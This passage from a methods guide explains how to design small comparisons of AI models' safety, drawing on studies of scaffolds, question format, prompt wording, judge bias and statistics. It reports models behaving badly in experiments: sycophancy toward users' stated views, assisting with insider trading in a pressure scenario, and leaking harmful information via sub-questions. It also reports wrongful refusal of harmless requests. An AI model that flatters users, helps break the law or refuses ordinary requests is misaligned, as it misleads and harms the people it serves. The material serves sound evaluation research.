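Running models A and B under identical settings and again under recommended ones shows whether the choice of settings affects A's lead. A factorial design, which runs every model under every combination of conditions, also tests whether that choice matters more when another condition changes, such as the judge.

### What a factorial design adds

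Suppose A refuses 24 of the 30 requests whatever the conditions, while B's count depends on both the word limit and the judge:

| B's refusals | Judge searches for stock phrases | Judge is a language model |
|---|---|---|
| With the 50-word limit | 18 | 24 |
| Without it | 24 | 24 |

With the limit, B declines six requests just by changing the subject, which the phrase search misses. Without the limit, B also has room to write "I can't help with that", which the search detects. A tester who changes only the limit or only the judge will attribute the gap to whichever one they changed. If the two effects were separate, making both changes would raise B's count by 12, to 30. In the fourth cell it rises by only six, because the error occurs only when the length limit and the phrase search are used together.

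A factorial design also shows whether a condition changes the models' ranking or only their scores. A condition that lowers both models' refusal rates by ten points doesn't change A's lead over B. To reverse the ranking, it would have to lower A's rate more than B's, by a margin larger than A's lead.

These designs need many runs because each added condition multiplies the number. Interactions are also harder to measure than gaps. If A's lead falls from 20 points to zero when the tester removes the limit, the standard error of that fall is about 15.5 points without pairing, and the 95% interval runs from −10 to 50. Thirty requests may therefore be too few to detect even an interaction that removes the whole lead.

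### Six models, each called in four ways

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether safety scores change when a scaffold, software that adds steps around the model, handles the question. The preregistered study compared direct calls with three scaffolds:

- *ReAct* lets the model reason and use simple tools, such as a calculator, before it answers.
- The *multi-agent* scaffold has the same model criticise the answer under a different system prompt, after which the model may revise the answer once.
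- *Map-reduce* has the model split the question into sub-questions, answer each in a separate call, and combine the results in a final call.

Six models answered 2,617 questions in each of the four ways, for a total of 62,808 answers. The questions came from BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), XSTest and OR-Bench (refusals), and a sycophancy test in which users describe themselves and their views before asking for the model's opinion. The analysis in the revised paper of autumn 2026 covers the 60,112 answers left after exclusions.

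Averaged over models and benchmarks, 75.9% of answers were safe with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. The average was therefore about seven points lower with map-reduce than with direct calls, and less than one point lower with the other two scaffolds, but these differences varied much more between individual models. The table leaves out Gemini 3 Pro, which has no valid sycophancy results.

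| Model | All benchmarks, direct | All benchmarks, map-reduce | Sycophancy resisted, direct | Sycophancy resisted, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 69.7% | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 66.5% | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 66.8% | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 55.1% | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 67.9% | 11.0% | 29.8% |

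Opus leads Llama by 18.2 points across all benchmarks with direct calls, but by only 1.8 with map-reduce, which could be noise. Llama moves from last of these five models to second, although its map-reduce score is too close to those of Mistral and GPT-5.2 to rank the three.

On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8. Each model answered about 500 of these questions per condition, so both changes are well beyond sampling noise. Opus led GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points with direct calls but trailed it by 13.6 with map-reduce. The average for the five models moved only from 33.8% to 34.2% because the changes largely cancelled out.

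Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions that the models wrote. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions in 50.4% of cases. It resisted sycophancy in 18.7% of those cases and 46.0% of the others. Llama included such details in only 25.8% of cases, and it also resisted less often in those cases. The details may sway the model calls that answer the sub-questions. However, this analysis came after the main results and relied on a keyword search, and the questions that lead a model to mention politics may be ones where it is more likely to agree with the user anyway.

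### The same number of calls with different instructions

A scaffold adds both calls and instructions. To separate their effects, Gringras ran 300 BBQ questions through four-call chains whose instructions differed only in wording, ranging from neutral to an insistent demand to check for bias. Some BBQ questions give enough context to identify the right person, while for others the right answer is "unknown".

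The insistent wording lowered accuracy in all six models compared with direct calls, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Most of the drop came from questions whose context gave the answer, where the share of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. The neutral chain made just as many calls but had much smaller effects, so the instructions caused most of the drop.

The order of the six models stayed the same, but the gap between the best and the worst grew from about 8 points to about 27. A large interaction can therefore leave a ranking unchanged, but it often changes how far one model leads another, which may matter more to a customer.

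### Multiple choice against open questions

In a further experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions, both as multiple choice and as open questions without answer options:

| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Open | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
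| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), Gringras's first account of the study, reported a multiple-choice score of 83.0% on BBQ, which made the change more than three times as large as in the revised paper. The revised paper does not explain the new figure.

In the revised data, the gap between the best and worst model on BBQ shrinks from 6.7 points (eight answers in 120) to 2.5 points (three answers) when the questions are open. Scores close to 100% leave little room for differences, so the narrower gap is weak evidence that the models are equally unbiased.

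The two formats were also scored differently. A program read the letter of each multiple-choice answer, while a language model judged the open answers, so a lenient judge could account for some of the increases. Gringras at first thought this unlikely because leniency should also have raised the scores on MMLU and the facts about AI. But knowledge questions are harder without options, since the model can no longer recognise or guess the answer, and this could have offset the effect of leniency. The ten questions about AI are also too few to show whether the judge was lenient. In the revised paper, Gringras accepts that these controls cannot rule out leniency and attributes the gaps to the format and its scoring method together.

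Question format changed the ranking of GPT-5.2 and Opus on the sycophancy questions. GPT-5.2 led by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% when the questions were open-ended. The reversal is large, but it is based on 70 questions. On the 500 multiple-choice questions in the main study, Opus led by 49.0% to 42.5% with direct calls. The order of these two models therefore seems to depend on which questions are asked as well as on the format.

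### Tracing a scaffold effect to missing answer options

Map-reduce lowered scores most on TruthfulQA, where the average fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. Gringras recorded the prompts at each step to find out why. The answer options appeared in 75 of 150 prompts that asked a model to split up a question, but in only 8 of 423 prompts that asked it to answer a sub-question. At that stage the model was answering open questions, and the final call then had to match its answers to the options.

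Gringras then put the options back into the sub-question prompts. In the paper's first version, this recovered 40% to 89% of the loss in four models. In another comparison, the scaffold seemed to make no difference when the format stayed the same. Gringras concluded that the scaffold effect was mostly a format effect.

The revised paper attributes only part of the loss to the missing options. The scaffold in the other comparison gave each of three calls the whole question, including the options, and then combined their answers. It produced 738 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 in multiple choice, the same number as direct calls. This suggests that combining several answers does no harm on average, but the comparison cannot measure the harm from splitting a question up.

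The missing options are still a plausible cause of much of the loss, because restoring them improved most models' scores. The scores did not fully recover, which suggests that dividing a question into parts can also mislead a model. Without the recorded prompts, a tester could easily have mistaken the whole loss for a weakening of the models' safety training.

### False findings from scoring code

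Two programming errors nearly produced striking results in a side experiment with commercial agent frameworks. In one of them, a program that searched for a single capital letter as the answer treated the "I" in "I can determine that..." as a choice. Answers averaged 765 characters in one framework and one character in another, so the error affected the first much more. It created a 48-point gap between them, which fell to 15 points when Gringras restricted the search to valid options.

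The other program left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts. No model chose "unknown", so the frameworks appeared to have made every model biased. Gringras found both errors by reading the prompts and answers. Reanalysing the main results under hundreds of combinations of analytic choices did not reveal the letter-matching error.

Even a reasonable scoring rule can affect one model more than others. Llama 4 often produces long reasoning that mentions several options before its final answer. Scoring the last valid answer in each response instead of the first raised its BBQ score from 76.7% to 93.0%, but did not materially change the other models' scores.

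Scoring refusals caused similar trouble. An early version of the study used a program that searched for refusal phrases, although the registered plan called for a language model as judge. The two methods agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 over 11,622 responses. Rescoring with the judge reversed, weakened or qualified four of five exploratory findings. For example, the share of sub-question answers scored as leaking harmful information in one analysis fell from 39.3% to 4.4%, and DeepSeek's apparent 14.2-point softening on borderline requests became a 3.6-point change in the opposite direction.

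In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras describes a joint exercise in late 2024 by the US and UK AI safety institutes and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre. All three ran the GSM8K mathematics test on the same model, with eight worked examples in the prompt, and got different scores. They traced the discrepancy to token limits and to how their programs read the answers. Verma's experiment on the same test showed that a difference in token limits alone could cause such a discrepancy.

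The three institutes knew they were testing the same model, so any difference larger than noise had to come from the set-up. If they had tested different models, they could have mistaken an effect of the set-up for a difference between the models.

### Limits of the scaffolding study

The study's sycophancy data mistakenly included 2,000 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. In the initially reported results, Gemini ranked last on sycophancy, at 6.0%, and all three scaffolds improved the average by at least two points. After Gringras excluded these answers, only the multi-agent scaffold still produced a statistically significant improvement.

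A configuration error also set the token cap at 1,024 for all conditions, although the plan allowed 2,048 for scaffolded calls. On the refusal questions, Gemini's final call used at least 1,000 tokens in 695 of 1,656 logged responses (42%), compared with 30 of 1,784 (2%) for GPT-5.2. The cap may therefore have truncated many more of Gemini's answers than GPT-5.2's.

The scoring of unreadable answers also affects some comparisons. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 14.7 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe and by 10.7 if the analysis drops them. For Gemini with ReAct, dropping them turns a loss of 1.6 points into a gain of 0.6.

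Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models, so decisions about prompts and answer formats could have unintentionally suited Opus. Leaving Opus out reduces the average loss from map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6, which is still statistically significant, while the small effects of the other two scaffolds lose significance. The map-reduce result therefore doesn't depend on Opus's scores, but another team would have to repeat the test with independently built software to check whether Gringras's software treated all six models equally.

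The study also asked whether an overall safety score can rank models reliably. The generalizability coefficient is

G = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_e),

where σ²_m is the variance in the models' true average safety and σ²_e is the error variance that comes from using only a few benchmarks and scaffolds. A value near 1 means that the ranking should hold up on other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind. A value near 0 means that it reflects little more than the ones in the test.

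The revised estimate is 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The interval is wide partly because only five models had complete data. The first account's conclusion that no overall score could be reliable was based on Gringras's first estimate of 0, which also had a wide interval, up to 0.75. The data are too uncertain to justify relying on an overall score or to show that such a score is useless.

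Gringras also reports that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variance in the answers and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. These figures are a poor guide to rankings, because every model scores lower on the sycophancy test than on BBQ, which adds to the benchmark's share without changing the order of the models. The interactions are more useful for ranking models. The interaction between model and benchmark explains 1.9% of the variance, and the interaction between model and scaffold explains 0.5%.

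### Rewording a handful of prompts

Few testers can collect 60,000 answers. In mid-2026, a small team spent five days on a project that tested 14 models with varied prompt wording. The final run cost about $80. The tests covered honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy, with only two or three base prompts for each. A language model wrote 26 variations of these, for example by adding typing errors, changing the tone or presenting the situation as hypothetical. Each model answered each base prompt 20 times and each variation four times.

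The results did not support the team's expectation that larger changes in wording would have larger effects, or that more capable models would be more stable. Hypothetical framing consistently increased sycophancy. The increase was larger in less capable models, but a few weak Llama models largely accounted for that trend. On the sycophancy test, almost all the models varied more between wordings than between repeats of the original prompt. This pattern was less clear on the other two tests.

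The project could therefore show that wording sometimes matters, but for most variations it could not show how much or in which direction. If a model behaves dishonestly half the time, a rate based on four answers has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1, so they could barely fall or rise any further. With 14 models, 26 variations and three tests, there are 1,092 possible comparisons, and about 55 of them would reach p < 0.05 by chance if wording had no effect.

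More repeats would have reduced the noise, but all 26 variations of a prompt share the same plot, so a model's reaction to them may be weak evidence of how it would react to a different plot. A team with the same budget could have tested fewer variations on more scenarios.

Larger tests can also be too small to detect the effect of prompt wording. Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with 198 questions, using different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of the same set-up varied by about as much.

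A range like this also tends to widen as a tester tries more set-ups. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of two points, the best and worst of ten will typically be about six points apart. Epoch AI's result doesn't prove that the prompt has no effect, because random variation could hide a real difference of a few points.

Epoch AI reports larger effects for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, changing only the scaffold changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. An agent's scaffold determines which tools it has as well as how the task is worded, so a finding that prompts hardly matter on science questions may not apply to agents.

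### A published prompt and its close variants

Even many repeats of a single prompt can mislead. Another experiment started from a published scenario that pressures a model to trade on inside information. The researchers wrote 200 variants with the same meaning, from much shorter to much longer than the original, and ran each one 100 times per model.

Claude Sonnet 4 never assisted with the insider trading. Llama 3.3 assisted in more than 85% of runs with the exact published prompt, but in about 1% with shorter variants. Qwen 3's rate rose from 0% with much shorter variants to about 30% with slightly shorter ones. Llama 2's rate rose with prompt length, and was about the same for the published prompt as for other prompts of similar length.

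The researchers suggest that the published prompt had entered the newer models' training data and made the bad behaviour more likely. This is possible, but they did not examine the training data. Short variants may also leave out details that put pressure on the model, even if the basic situation is the same. A better test would also compare long and short versions of several unpublished scenarios. If the longer versions also produced more insider trading, the prompt's length or detail would be a more likely cause than its publication.

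Whatever the cause, the prompt's wording changes the comparison between models. Llama 3.3 looks far more willing to break the law than Claude Sonnet 4 with the published prompt, but the two are about one percentage point apart with the shorter variants. With 100 runs per prompt, sampling noise is too small to explain this change. A tester using only the published prompt would have had no sign that the result depended on it.

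## How to design a small comparison that controls these confounds

The tester who compared A and B used one wording of the word limit, one answer per request and a judge that nobody had checked. A better design needs more calls, but many of its improvements require little more than planning.

### Start with the claim

"A is safer than B" is too vague to test. The tester could, for example, define two estimands instead. The first is the difference between the two models' chances of refusing a harmful request of the kind the product receives, given one attempt at the product's normal temperature and no length limit. The second is how much that difference changes when the system prompt sets a 50-word limit.

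Writing this down forces the tester to make other decisions, such as whether a safe partial answer counts as a refusal and what token cap is high enough for both models to finish.

Such details are best settled on requests that will not count towards the result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on separate items from those used for the final score. It suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for adjustment, but adds that the absolute number matters more than the share. A tester who only needs to check the software and the judge's instructions can write a dozen extra requests to do so.

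### Cross the models with the length conditions

The new test uses a factorial design with four cells, in which both models answer every request with and without the limit.

One hundred harmful requests are enough to detect a large interaction (see the calculation below). The tester adds 50 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer. If the limit makes B refuse fewer requests of both kinds, B has become more compliant in general. If only its refusals of harmful requests fall, the limit has made B worse at telling the two apart. The harmless requests also show whether A, which has the higher refusal rate, wrongly refuses ordinary users.

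With three answers per request in each cell, the test needs

150 requests × 2 models × 2 length conditions × 3 answers = 1,800 calls.

The tester should shuffle all the calls into a single random order. If all of A's calls run in the morning and all of B's in the afternoon, a busier server or an unannounced update could affect only B. In a random order, such changes affect all four cells about equally and add noise instead of bias. If one machine can't keep both open models loaded, the tester can alternate between them in short blocks with matched batch sizes.

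The tester could word the limit differently for each of the three answers: "Answer in at most 50 words", "Keep your answer to 50 words or fewer" and "Use no more than 50 words". The result then depends less on one phrase, without requiring more answers. But if the labels differ, the tester can't tell whether the wording or random sampling caused the difference.

### Calculate the interaction

Suppose the harmful requests give these refusal rates:

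| | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| 50-word limit | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two leads, or 20 − 0 = 20 points. Statisticians call this a difference of differences. If the analysis treats the four cells as unrelated samples with one answer per request, the standard error is

√[(0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.24) / n],

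where each number in the brackets is p(1 − p) for one cell. As before, the 95% margin is about 30 points either way with 30 requests. With 100 requests it is about 17 points.

Pairing can narrow it further. For each request, the tester subtracts the change in B's refusals from the change in A's, then calculates the variance of these differences. Suppose that when the limit is added, A switches from refusal to compliance on 5% of requests and from compliance to refusal on another 5%. B switches to compliance on 25% and to refusal on 5%. The variance is 0.10 for A's changes and 0.30 − 0.20² = 0.26 for B's. If the two models' changes are unrelated, the variance of the differences is the sum, 0.36. This is half the unpaired figure of 0.72, so pairing has the same effect as doubling the number of requests.

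Repeats reduce only the part of this variance that comes from sampling. If that part is 0.20, averaging three answers lowers the total from 0.36 to 0.16 + 0.20/3, or about 0.23.

| 95% margin for the interaction | 30 requests | 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 30 points | 17 points |
| Paired, one answer | 21 points | 12 points |
| Paired, average of three answers | 17 points | 9 points |

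Under the same assumptions, the full design has an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of roughly 13 points. It could easily miss a 5-point interaction, which might still matter to a company choosing between the models.

### Use a placebo for the prompt change

Adding any sentence to a prompt can change some answers. To isolate the effect of the word limit, the tester can compare the limit instruction with a sentence of similar length that should not matter, such as "Answer in the language of the question". The total stays at 1,800 calls if this sentence is added to the no-limit prompt, and rises to 2,700 if it is tested as a third condition alongside the unchanged prompt.

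*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how a test without a paraphrase control can give misleading evidence of gender bias. When the researchers changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased a sentence in each question, it changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

They then reanalysed an earlier study that reported that medical models were sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. For each edit, they had a language model write a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the tokens. Only 5 of 120 tests found a larger effect from the original edit than from the paraphrase, which is about what chance would produce. The method still detected a clear gender bias on a task that involved guessing people's occupations from short biographies.

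*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports a similar result for a small model trained on French. Adding a list of French–English word pairs to English test questions raised scores by 2.33 points, but adding a list of unrelated statements raised them by 2.60 points, so the first gain does not show that the model was using the translations.

For A and B, the direction of the changes matters as well as the number. Suppose the limit flips 15 labels, all from refusal to compliance, while the placebo flips 14, half in each direction. The flip rates are almost equal, but only the limit changes the refusal rate, lowering it by 15 points. The tester should therefore compare the net changes.

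A placebo sentence could have its own effect. For instance, the sentence about language might make a model treat the request as a translation task. Using two or three different placebo sentences reduces this risk.

### Hide the conditions from the judge and check its labels

The judge should receive the answers in random order, without the model's name or the system prompt. The tester should also remove phrases in which a model names itself or its developer. This blinding is only partial, because a judge can still see which answers are short.

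All the labels should come from one version of the judge. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open models score the same proposals for machine-learning research. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each. The same Mistral model still separated good work from bad on code reviews, so a judge that works for one task may fail on another. A tester who has to change judges partway through should relabel every answer.

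A judge can agree well with a person and still produce false findings, because its few errors can fall mostly on one condition. The usual check, which compares some of the judge's labels with a person's and reports how well they agree, is therefore not enough. In one simulation in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 produced false findings about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

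In another of Arawjo's examples, a fictional student tests whether new style rules improve written feedback, using a judge that gives longer text higher scores. The new rules make the feedback shorter, and Arawjo constructed the data so that the judge's bias almost exactly cancels a real improvement of 1.5 points out of 25. The judge's scores show almost no difference (−0.08 points, 95% interval −1.15 to 0.98). After a correction based on 15 hand-labelled answers per version, the estimated improvement is 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32). A 50-word limit could cause the same problem because it shortens answers in only one condition.

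The correction is called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, it adds the average error in the hand-labelled sample to the judge's result:

corrected result = judge's result on all requests + average of (hand result − judge's result) on the labelled requests.

Suppose the judge's labels give the 20-point interaction above. The tester picks 30 of the 100 harmful requests at random and labels one answer to each in all four cells, 120 answers in total. The judge's only mistakes are in the cell for B with the limit, where it missed six refusals in which B changed the subject. The average correction is −6/30, or −20 points, and the corrected interaction is zero.

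The correction is estimated from 30 requests and has a standard error of about 7 points, which alone gives the corrected interaction a margin of error of roughly 14 points. Subtracting the judge's average error and then analysing all 100 requests as if the labels were perfect would ignore this uncertainty.

Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies the correction and adjusts the weight of the judge's labels. It recommends at least 30 hand labels per condition and gives no corrected results with fewer than 15. It currently can't apply the correction to repeated runs or to designs that cross two factors, but the tester can still use the formula above on the request-by-request differences.

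The tester has to pick a random sample of answers to label. If the tester rereads only B's compliant answers because they look suspicious, they will correct errors that favour A and miss any that favour B. The labeller should not know which model or condition produced each answer, and the tester must not use the same labels to adjust the judge's instructions.

A judge saves less work in a small test than one might expect. Arawjo gives the number of hand labels that a corrected result is worth as

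n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)],

where n is the number of hand labels, N is the total number of answers in the condition, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the person's. With n = 30, N = 100 and ρ² = 0.4, the result is about as precise as one based on 42 hand labels. With 1,000 answers it would be worth 49. For the original 60 answers, labelling everything by hand is the better choice.

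### Write the plan down before running the test

Preregistration means recording a dated plan before collecting the data. Hermann and colleagues mention two free websites for this, AsPredicted and the Open Science Framework. For A and B, the plan would include the requests, the settings, the judge's version and instructions, the treatment of partial or cut-off answers, and the main comparison.

The tester should also fix the number of requests in advance. Suppose the tester checks the result after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 requests and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. If the models do not differ, the chance of a false finding is about 14% instead of 5%. Trying several judges or wordings and reporting the most striking result also makes a false finding more likely.

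Testers can change their plan if they record why. Zhang and Yang fixed their prompts, code and analysis before each of six stages and later logged 17 amendments, each before seeing the results it affected. Such a log lets readers judge whether an amendment might have favoured one outcome.

Preregistration does not make a test valid. By reading the questions he had registered as a test of sycophancy, Gringras discovered that they actually tested factual knowledge. He kept them as a control and added a new sycophancy test in an addendum. Because the original plan was registered, readers can see this change.

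### Show that two models are similar

Finding no significant difference between A and B does not show that they are equally safe. The original gap was not significant in an unpaired test, but its 95% interval ran from −3 to 43 points, so A could still refuse far more often than B.

Equivalence testing is a way to test whether the gap is small enough not to matter. According to *Equivalence Testing Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), it began in drug research, where a manufacturer has to show that two formulations have similar enough effects. In the standard procedure, the tester chooses a margin, such as 5 points, and then runs two one-sided tests. The first tests the hypothesis that A's refusal rate is at least 5 points higher than B's, and the second tests the hypothesis that it is at least 5 points lower. If the tester can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, the models can be called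 equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and 5.

Small tests rarely show that two models' refusal rates are equivalent within 5 points. If A and B both refuse 80% of 30 requests, the unpaired 90% interval for the difference runs from −17 to 17 points. With 100 requests, it runs from −9 to 9. If both models have a true refusal rate of 80%, an unpaired test needs about 1,100 requests per model to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Pairing the results by request narrows the interval considerably if the models usually agree. If they disagree on only 10 of 100 requests, five in each direction, the interval extends just over 5 points either way, which is still slightly too wide to show equivalence.

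The margin should reflect how large a difference would matter in practice. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to compare eight high-scoring models, because the gap between them and the next group was 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. For a safety test, a company could base the margin on how many extra harmful answers per hundred requests would make it choose the other model.

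A tester who sees the interval before choosing a margin can always pick one wide enough to contain it. If the interval runs from −9 to 9, the tester can fairly report that the data rule out gaps larger than 9 points. To call the models equivalent, the tester also needs a separate reason to think that a 9-point gap is unimportant.

A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. In Gringras's study, two scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Both effects were significant but within the 2-point margin he had set in advance. That result applies only to the average, which can hide differences between models. In the example above, the limit lowers the average refusal rate of A and B by 10 points, although it has no effect on A and lowers B's rate by 20.

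### When to use a hierarchical model

The answers in the new design are nested. Each request has several answers, and each subject, such as drugs or computer crime, has several requests. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommend hierarchical Bayesian models for data like these. A simple version for A and B is

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + bM + cL + dML + u,

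where p is the probability of refusal, M is 1 for model B and 0 for A, and L is 1 with the limit and 0 without it. The coefficient d measures the interaction. The term u is different for each request and allows some to be easier to refuse than others. The tester can add similar terms for subjects.

The main advantage is partial pooling, which moves estimates from small groups towards the overall average. Suppose A refuses all five requests about drugs and 80% of requests overall. An estimate from the five drug requests alone would be 100%, which is implausibly certain. If the variation between subjects justifies counting the overall average as ten extra requests, eight of them refused, the pooled estimate is (5 + 8)/15, or 87%.

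*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods that ignore nesting can produce false differences between models. Its hierarchical models gave the most stable estimates on a test of agents, but they belong to the same HiBayES package, so this is not independent support. Arawjo, however, says such models are hard to fit to small evaluations. Both views can be right. Bayesian models can give stable estimates from little data because they start from prior assumptions, but the estimates depend more on those assumptions when there is less data. A tester should therefore check whether other reasonable assumptions change the conclusion.

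The coefficient d is also easy to misread because it is on a log-odds scale, where a fall from 98% to 95% is as large as a fall from 60% to 37%. If A's refusal rate fell by the first amount and B's by the second, d would be zero even though the gap between the models had grown by 20 percentage points. The tester should convert the results to percentage points before reporting them.

This design has the same requests and the same number of answers in every cell, so it is enough to average the three answers to each request and analyse the differences. A hierarchical model is worth the extra work if some answers are missing, if the tester wants separate estimates for small groups of requests, or if several judges label the answers. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a framework for the case with several judges that assesses them and answers the main question in the same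 analysis. None of these analyses can support a claim about architectures from A and B alone.

### What to cut when money is short

Even in the smallest test, the tester should use the same requests for both models, shuffle the calls, hide the conditions from the judge, save the logs and write down the plan, since none of these steps needs extra calls. The table shows one order for cutting the other controls, with each row including the cuts above it.

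| Cut | Calls left | Claim to give up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | |
| One answer per cell instead of three | 600 | How consistently each model treats the same request |
| No condition without the limit | 300 | Whether the limit affects the gap, and how the models behave without it |
| No harmless requests | 200 | Whether A is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones |
| 30 harmful requests instead of 100 | 60 | Anything about moderate gaps, or that the models are equivalent |

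It is best to cut repeats first, because dropping them removes two thirds of the calls and widens the margin of error for the interaction only from 9 points to 12. What to cut next depends on the claim being tested. A company that will always use the 50-word limit loses nothing important by dropping the condition without it. If the aim is to find out which model is safer in general, it is better to drop the condition with the limit.

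At the earlier rate of 60 answers per afternoon, one person could label all 200 by hand in three or four afternoons, which would remove the need for a judge model and its correction. The last row is the original test of A and B. It is still useful as a pilot or for finding very large gaps, but the tester should report it as such.

### How the design fits official guidance

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The voluntary guide covers choosing, running and reporting automated tests, and the International Network's July 2026 guidance builds on it. The design above follows the Network's advice to calculate the number of items in advance, run each item several times and check the judge against human labels.

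The Network also advises evaluators to record the provider and whether its safeguards were on, and to compare early results with published scores. A large discrepancy can reveal that a provider is running a faulty or compressed version of the model.

Its advice that evaluators may adjust their prompts to reduce refusals would be harmful in a refusal test. The guidance is mainly about measuring the most that a model can do, where refusals interfere with the measurement. Doing this for A and B would change the behaviour under study, and if B's prompts received more attention than A's, the adjustment would itself create a gap between the models.

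The table below lists the main controls, including those from earlier sections, and what a reader needs in order to check them.

| Possible cause of a false difference | Control | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the answers or the choice of requests | Enough requests, paired analysis, repeats | Counts for each cell, number of requests on which the models disagree, interval for the gap |
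| A length instruction that affects the models differently | Cross the models with the length conditions | All four refusal rates and the interaction with its interval |
| Sensitivity to any change in the prompt | Placebo sentence, several wordings | Exact wordings and the net change under each |
| Answers cut off by a token cap | High cap | Cap and share of answers cut off, for each model |
| Server load, updates or different providers | Random order, fixed versions where possible | Dates, provider, model version, temperature and other settings |
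| Filters or fallback models | Separate label for blocked or rerouted requests | Number of such requests for each model |
| Judge errors that favour one model or condition | Blinding, one judge version, random hand labels, correction | Judge's version and instructions, errors in each cell, results before and after correction |
| A general tendency to refuse | Harmless requests | Refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests |
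| Selective reporting | Preregistration | Plan, amendments and every condition tested |
| Training differences mistaken for architecture | Several independent matched pairs | What is known about each model's training, or a claim limited to the models tested |
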